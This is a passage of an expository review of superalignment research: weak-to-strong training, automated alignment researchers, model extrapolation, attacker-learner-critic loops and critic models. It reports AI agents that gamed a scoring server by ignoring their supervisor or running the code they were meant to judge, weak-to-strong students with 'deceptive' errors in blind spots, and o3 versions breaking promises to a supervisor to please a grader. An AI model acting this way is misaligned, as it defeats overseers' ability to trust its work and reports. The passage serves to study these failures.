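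"Deception" is a strong word for this, because even a student that made new mistakes at random would have a positive score. Some of those mistakes would land in the blind spot. The supervisor's labels are also less reliable there, so they do less to counteract a competing goal. Yang and colleagues have better evidence than the positive scores. With GPT-2-XL as supervisor, the score grew faster than the blind spot as the students got stronger. That doesn't show that any model was trying to hide something, but the supervisor will miss these mistakes whatever their cause, so the objection to weak-to-strong training holds even if they aren't deception.

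Training only on labels that were correct and that the supervisor was confident about did not reduce the scores, so a filter like Shi and colleagues' could raise accuracy without fixing this problem. Bootstrapping helped, though Yang and colleagues describe the benefit as limited. When the weak model taught an intermediate model, which then taught Mistral 7B, the scores were consistently lower than with direct teaching, probably because the intermediate model had some of the knowledge the weak one lacked.

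A later study, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026), compared four training pipelines on two safety datasets. Its results suggest that variance in the strong model's predictions could be an early sign of such failures.

### Handing the problem to AI researchers

PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, which makes weak-to-strong training a convenient problem to automate. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* AI agents that proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and built on the results. The researchers did part of the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Jiaxin Wen, one of the two lead authors, had earlier led the experiment with Huang on RLHF and misleading answers.

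In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days on four of the most promising existing methods, using a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to supervise a 4-billion-parameter one, and reached a PGR of 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, or 800 hours combined, and reached 97%. Their work cost about $18,000. The agents shared their findings on a forum, and a server returned the PGR of each idea they submitted.

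The best method, developed on chat data, also reached 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 75% on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. This suggests that the 97% result is partly due to tuning the methods to two particular small models. It isn't strong evidence that the approach fails at scale, because Anthropic tested only one idea with a simple scoring method.

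The scoring server is a bigger limitation because it needs correct labels, which nobody could supply for a task beyond human ability. The agents' methods may not use those labels in training, but the agents used the scores to decide which methods to keep.

Some agents also cheated. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the result. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries. The first trick resembles Shi and colleagues' second stage, which also trains on a strong model's own most common answers. This similarity points to a weakness in PGR as a measure of alignment. A student can score well on mathematics while learning little from its supervisor, because the right answer doesn't depend on the supervisor's preferences.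 On a question about how cautious medical advice should be, even a very capable student could do the wrong thing if it ignored its supervisor.

In August 2026 Anthropic released a follow-up in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks for problems such as deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. This is closer to what people usually mean by alignment. The accompanying paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), covers ten failures that researchers can already measure. It doesn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

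### Extrapolation without a supervisor

Huang and colleagues' discussion of weak-to-strong generalization includes no experiment of their own in OpenAI's set-up. The group's model extrapolation method originally had a similar name, but it involves no weak supervisor. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) called it ExPO in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*. They use "weak" for two existing versions of one model and "strong" for a third version that they hope will be better aligned. The paper's later title, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, avoids the confusion. The figures below are from the 2024 version.

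With $\theta_0$ for the weights before alignment training and $\theta_1$ for the weights after it, the new model's weights are:

$$\theta_2=\theta_1+\alpha(\theta_1-\theta_0)$$

If training moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the new weight is $0.60+0.3\times0.10=0.63$. The same calculation applies to every weight, with no further training.

To see why this might help, let $\Omega(\theta)$ be how well a model with weights $\theta$ matches human preferences, and let $\Delta\theta=\theta_1-\theta_0$. For a small step,

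$$\Omega(\theta_1+\alpha\Delta\theta)\approx\Omega(\theta_1)+\alpha\,\nabla\Omega(\theta_1)\cdot\Delta\theta$$

The last term is positive if $\Omega$ is still rising in the direction of training when training stops. Zheng and colleagues think this is likely, partly because the KL penalty in RLHF keeps the model close to where it started. If training has reached or passed the best point in that direction, extrapolation will not help and could make the model worse.

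They tested ExPO on twelve open models with 1.8 to 70 billion parameters, using a separate reward model to choose $\alpha$. The main measure was how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to those of a GPT-4 baseline, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers. All twelve models improved on this measure, by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. Tulu 2 70B gained the most, rising from 21.2% to 25.7%.

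In a controlled experiment, Huang and his coauthors trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on different amounts of preference data. With 20% of the data it scored 12.9%, and ExPO raised this to 21.3%. The model trained on all the data scored 17.3%, or 20.2% with ExPO. Getting a higher score with less training is useful for a group without much computing power. But with 40% of the data, ExPO raised the score only from 14.6% to 16.6%.

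Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model trained on 40% of the data had learned to write longer answers as a shortcut. The preferred responses in the training data averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so length was an easy pattern to learn. Even a small $\alpha$ made this model's answers much longer without a lasting improvement in reward. Longer answers may also explain some of the larger gains elsewhere. For example, one 20-billion-parameter model gained 10.1 points before the adjustment for length and only 2.4 after it.

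ExPO therefore does not protect against the wrong labels in Huang's definition of superalignment. It strengthens whatever the model learned in alignment training, so if the annotators all preferred a persuasive mistake, ExPO would push the model further towards it.

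## The loop of attacker, learner and critic

Extrapolation can only strengthen what a model has already learned. To find a model's mistakes and correct them, Huang and colleagues propose a loop of three models. If the task is programming, one round might go like this:

1. The attacker writes a problem that the learner may fail, such as a function that returns the median of any list of numbers.
2. The learner writes a function that sorts the list and returns the element at the middle position. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 it returns 3.
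3. The critic explains that the right answer is 2.5, because a list of even length has two middle numbers and the function should average them.
4. The learner trains on this critique, and the attacker looks for another weakness.

People step in on a few cases. In this example, someone might have to decide what the function should return for an empty list. Otherwise the loop runs by itself from some seed input. The attacker, learner and critic can all be versions of the same model.

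Huang and colleagues call the framework conceptual and say that making it run smoothly in general will be very difficult. They expect it to be feasible first in mathematics and code, probably because tests and known answers can settle many disputes there.

They leave open when people should step in, which affects how many of the critic's errors reach the learner. Suppose the critic is wrong about 500 of 10,000 answers and people check 100 answers at random. They will find about five of the errors, and the learner will train on the rest. People could instead check the answers on which the critic is least confident, but they would miss the errors it makes with confidence.

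### The attacker and the case against fixed benchmarks

Huang and colleagues want an attacker partly because they distrust fixed benchmarks and want tests that change as models improve. Test questions leak into the training data of later models and inflate those models' scores. Most benchmarks also follow categories drawn up in advance, so they reveal only the weaknesses somebody thought to look for.

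The group's own attempt at this is *AutoDetect* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which uses three agents built on a strong language model. An examiner divides a task into topics, and a questioner writes five questions on each topic and then harder ones based on the target model's worst answers. An assessor studies the failures and suggests new topics. GPT-4 writes a reference answer to each question and scores the target's answer out of ten. A score of three or less counts as a failure.

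The average failure rate across instruction-following, mathematics and coding was 69.0% for Llama 2 7B, 36.1% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21.5% for Llama 3 70B. Some models that scored over 90% on school word problems made mistakes in simple geometry. Three annotators checked 150 examples and found 98.0% of the questions reasonable and 87.3% of the reference answers correct.

Cheng and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 1,000 of these questions and reference answers. Llama 2 70B rose from 51.9% to 65.0% on GSM8K, but Llama 3 70B, which was already at 92.2%, gained only 0.2 points.

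Huang and colleagues suggest training the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the critic gives the learner's answer a low rating. AutoDetect's results are a reason for caution. On instruction-following, a rival search method, OPRO, made Llama 2 7B fail 72.9% of the time, compared with 56.8% for AutoDetect. But training on OPRO's questions raised the model's score on the IFEval benchmark only from 32.3% to 34.8%, while training on AutoDetect's raised it to 42.5%. OPRO kept exploiting the same few weaknesses. An attacker trained with Huang's proposed reward could do the same, or write questions that have no answer, unless the reward also favours variety and solvable problems.

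AutoDetect also doesn't show that the loop works without a stronger model. The learners trained on GPT-4's answers, and most were much weaker than GPT-4. Cheng and colleagues say that finding weaknesses becomes markedly harder once the target is as good as the agents, which is the situation superalignment addresses. They still needed fixed benchmarks to show that their method helped.

### The learner

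Huang and colleagues ask how a learner should combine a lot of feedback from models with a little from people, and how it can learn from written critiques. They prefer critiques to numerical rewards because critiques carry more information and don't require a separate reward function, although someone still has to build a good critic.

The group's main contribution to training algorithms is efficient exact optimization (EXO). Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, start from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, here called $P^*$. They prove that maximizing that objective is the same as minimizing the first of these divergences, whereas DPO in its general form minimizes the second:

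$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(P_\theta\|P^*)=\sum_y P_\theta(y\mid x)\log\frac{P_\theta(y\mid x)}{P^*(y\mid x)}$$

$$\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(P^*\|P_\theta)=\sum_y P^*(y\mid x)\log\frac{P^*(y\mid x)}{P_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

A model that could represent $P^*$ perfectly would reach the same solution either way. Real models can't, so they have to compromise. Suppose that a question has two good answers and one bad one, and that the model can learn only one of two policies:

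| | Good answer A | Bad answer | Good answer B | EXO's divergence | DPO's divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target $P^*$ | 49% | 2% | 49% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Focused policy | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.63 | 1.58 |

DPO's divergence heavily penalizes a policy that rarely gives a good answer, so it favours the spread policy, which gives the bad answer a third of the time. EXO's divergence favours the focused policy, which rarely gives the bad answer but also almost never gives good answer B.

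Ji and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. In comparisons with summaries that human annotators had chosen, GPT-4 preferred the EXO model's summaries 55.0% of the time and the DPO model's 30.5% of the time. When both methods learned from a reward model instead of directly from preferences, the figures rose to 64.0% and 41.0%.

EXO is a better way to follow a reward, but it doesn't correct errors in that reward. Ji and colleagues still saw models over-optimize the reward, and they say an accurate reward model matters even more for EXO because EXO concentrates on the highest-scoring answers. They suggest updating the reward model as the learner changes. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), by another group, applies a similar idea to AI agents by training the critic and the learner together, but both learn from the same external reward model.

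EXO also learns from preferences or scores rather than written critiques, which other groups have worked on. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains a model to write critiques, and the model then answers questions directly. *Critique-Coder* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward a coding model when the verdict at the end of its critique is correct. This avoids training the model to copy flawed critiques, but it requires knowing which verdicts are correct.

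### The critic

A critic's explanations should be informative, faithful and "learnable", meaning that a learner can improve by training on them. Huang and colleagues regard all three as open problems. The group's critic, CritiqueLLM, has 6 billion parameters.

Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) trained the critic in *CritiqueLLM* on data from GPT-4. They first had GPT-4 criticize answers with the help of a reference answer. They then had it remove the comparisons with the reference but keep the details, so that the critic could learn to work without a reference. They also turned critiques of single answers into comparisons of two answers, and discarded comparisons when two ways of producing them gave different verdicts.

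When CritiqueLLM scored answers without a reference answer, its average scores for eight models had a correlation of 0.954 with people's average scores, almost as high as GPT-4's 0.997. For individual answers to the same question, the correlation was only 0.366, compared with 0.523 for GPT-4. Averaging over many answers hides many of the scoring errors. That is fine for ranking models, but Huang's loop trains on critiques of individual answers.

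Ke and colleagues also had ChatGPT revise its answers using the critiques. GPT-4's overall rating of the answers rose from 6.385 to 6.530 out of ten, but it fell from 6.160 to 6.000 for mathematics and from 5.318 to 5.136 for logic. In the failures, the team found that the critic had given misleading criticism of the reasoning. So the critiques made the answers worse in mathematics, one of the two areas where Huang expects the loop to work first. A test suite or proof checker could catch some of these errors, but then the reliable signal would come from the checker.

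### Actor and refiner

*SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the self-improvement that Huang has in mind. It uses two copies of a model, an actor that follows instructions and a refiner that judges and repairs the actor's answers. GPT-4o-mini supplied the refiner's first judgements. The two models then improved together over three rounds of 10,000 prompts each.

When the refiner rejects an answer, it writes several small revisions, judges each one, and keeps revising until one passes. The actor then trains with DPO on the failed answer and the repaired one. The revisions are small so that the actor doesn't learn from irrelevant differences between the two answers. For example, if the instruction is to end a story with a certain sentence, and the better answer also tells a different story, the actor may learn to prefer that story. In one test, training on pairs with different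 stories made a model worse than it was before training.

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 77.9% to 81.8% on IFEval, slightly above GPT-4 Turbo's 81.3%. The refiner's accuracy in judging whether answers followed instructions also rose, from 65.5% to 68.3%, passing GPT-4o-mini's 67.4%. This is encouraging for Huang because the student overtook the model that had supplied its first judgements.

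None of the group's four papers implements the whole loop. SPaR has no attacker, because the team prepared the prompts in advance, and AutoDetect has no critic that learns.

### What drives the improvement

Any loop like this depends on a model being better at checking answers than at producing them. Suppose that a model is right 40% of the time and answers a question four times independently. The chance that at least one answer is right is

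$$1-0.6^4\approx 0.87$$

A perfect checker would raise accuracy from 40% to 87% by picking the right answer whenever there is one, while picking at random would leave it at 40%. The model can train on the chosen answers and keep some of the gain.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the *generation-verification gap* as the accuracy of a model's answers after a checker has filtered or reweighted them, minus their accuracy before. If the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, the accuracy of the accepted answers is

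$$\frac{0.4\times0.9}{0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.3}\approx 67\%$$

and the gap is 27 percentage points. But if wrong answers are more persuasive, and the checker accepts 90% of them and only 60% of right ones, accuracy falls to 31%. Training on the accepted answers would then make the model worse.

Song and colleagues measured the gap on mathematics problems by sampling 128 answers to each. With nearly every method of checking, the smallest models had no positive gap, so they couldn't improve themselves. When one model checked another's answers, the gap grew with the checker's ability and shrank as the answering model got better. A critic that doesn't improve therefore becomes less useful as its learner improves. When models trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers, the gap fell to about zero within a few rounds, regardless of the model's size.

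The group's results show a similar slowdown. Three rounds of AutoDetect raised Llama 2 13B's score on IFEval by 9.0, 2.1 and 1.7 points, and three rounds of SPaR added 2.3, 0.8 and 0.7. Three rounds are too few to show when either method would stop producing gains.

Huang and colleagues call *Mind the Gap* the deepest theoretical analysis of self-refinement so far. They accept that self-improvement is still poorly understood and highlight Song and colleagues' finding that combining different ways of checking can help.

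### Shared blind spots

If the learner and the critic are versions of one model, the critic may miss the learner's mistakes because it would have made them itself. SPaR provides some evidence of this. Cheng and colleagues had both GPT-4o and the final refiner judge repairs of 200 faulty answers:

| Author of the repairs | Judged correct by GPT-4o | Judged correct by the final refiner |
|---|---|---|
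| GPT-4o-mini | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Refiner before self-play | 73.5% | 71.0% |
| Refiner after round 1 | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| Refiner after round 2 | 74.5% | 76.0% |
| Refiner after round 3 | 79.0% | 90.5% |

GPT-4o rated the repairs by GPT-4o-mini and the final refiner equally, but the final refiner rated its own 19.5 points higher than GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o may be biased towards GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model from the same family, so the refiner's true bias is uncertain. But the refiner's ratings for the first two rounds were close to GPT-4o's, and only its ratings of its own latest repairs differed so much. SPaR takes a majority vote among several of the refiner's judgements, but voting can't remove a bias that they all share.

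Ke and colleagues acknowledge this bias in their critic and recommend several evaluators with different base models. This sensible advice fits Huang's interest in combined checks. Models from different developers may still miss some of the same errors, since they learn from much of the same text.

### Loss of diversity

Huang and colleagues concede that repeated training on a model's own output can make the output less varied. Suppose a model gives an unusual but good kind of answer 1% of the time. In 100 samples, there is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that this answer never appears, and the next version has no example of it to learn from. A critic that prefers common answers would make this loss more likely.

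Huang and colleagues cite evidence that the decline is especially clear in creative tasks, and that fresh data can slow but not stop it. An attacker could help by supplying new kinds of questions, but the learner could still give the same kind of answer to all of them. SPaR's models kept their scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and coding, but those tests count right answers and don't measure variety.

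Losing one of several correct methods may not matter much for a mathematics problem, but losing valid answers matters more for Huang's goal of aligning models with many cultures at once. If 1% of answers about family duties reflect a minority's norms, those answers could disappear in the same way, even though none of them is wrong.

### Learning to please the critic

A learner that trains on a critic's verdicts may learn to work out what the critic will reward, instead of learning to do what people want. The two look the same as long as the critic rewards the behaviour people want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

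Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took two versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each on invented documents such as memos and news articles. For one copy of each, the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, they swapped these preferences. The documents didn't describe how AI models behave, so the copies couldn't simply imitate behavior they had read about. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

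| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later version depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The team found a similar trend on 14 coding evaluations with harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the figures show what reinforcement learning can produce without it and don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

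This is probably the most serious objection to Huang's loop, because more rounds could make the problem worse. The usual remedy is to train on cases where the critic's preferences differ from the developer's, but that requires a grader that can distinguish between them. The critic may also be unusually easy for the learner to predict if both share a base model.

Huang and colleagues mention reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward, as a reason to check the evaluations themselves. They don't say how to do this when people can't judge the answers. Written critiques at least let people inspect the critic's reasons, but a persuasive explanation can mislead them, as the group's own RLHF experiment suggests.

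### Are these gains in alignment?

The group's results are mostly improvements in competence. IFEval has 541 instructions that a program can check, such as using a keyword a certain number of times. A model that does better on it is more useful, but it would also be better at following the same kind of instruction in a phishing email. *AutoDetect* states that it covers generic tasks and not security. In *SPaR*, Cheng and colleagues rightly argue that failures to follow instructions can themselves cause safety problems, but following instructions is only part of what people usually mean by human values.

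EXO comes closer because it learned from people's preferences about summaries and chatbot answers. In one experiment, human evaluators considered safety along with correctness, fluency and helpfulness. But Ji and colleagues used only the helpfulness half of a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness.

The loop would be harder to run on questions about values, most of which Huang and colleagues leave to future work. An attacker could easily write a hard question about whether to tell a dying relative the truth, and a critic could assess the answer thoughtfully, but no test suite could show that the critic was wrong. People would therefore have to check far more than the small share of cases that Huang has in mind.
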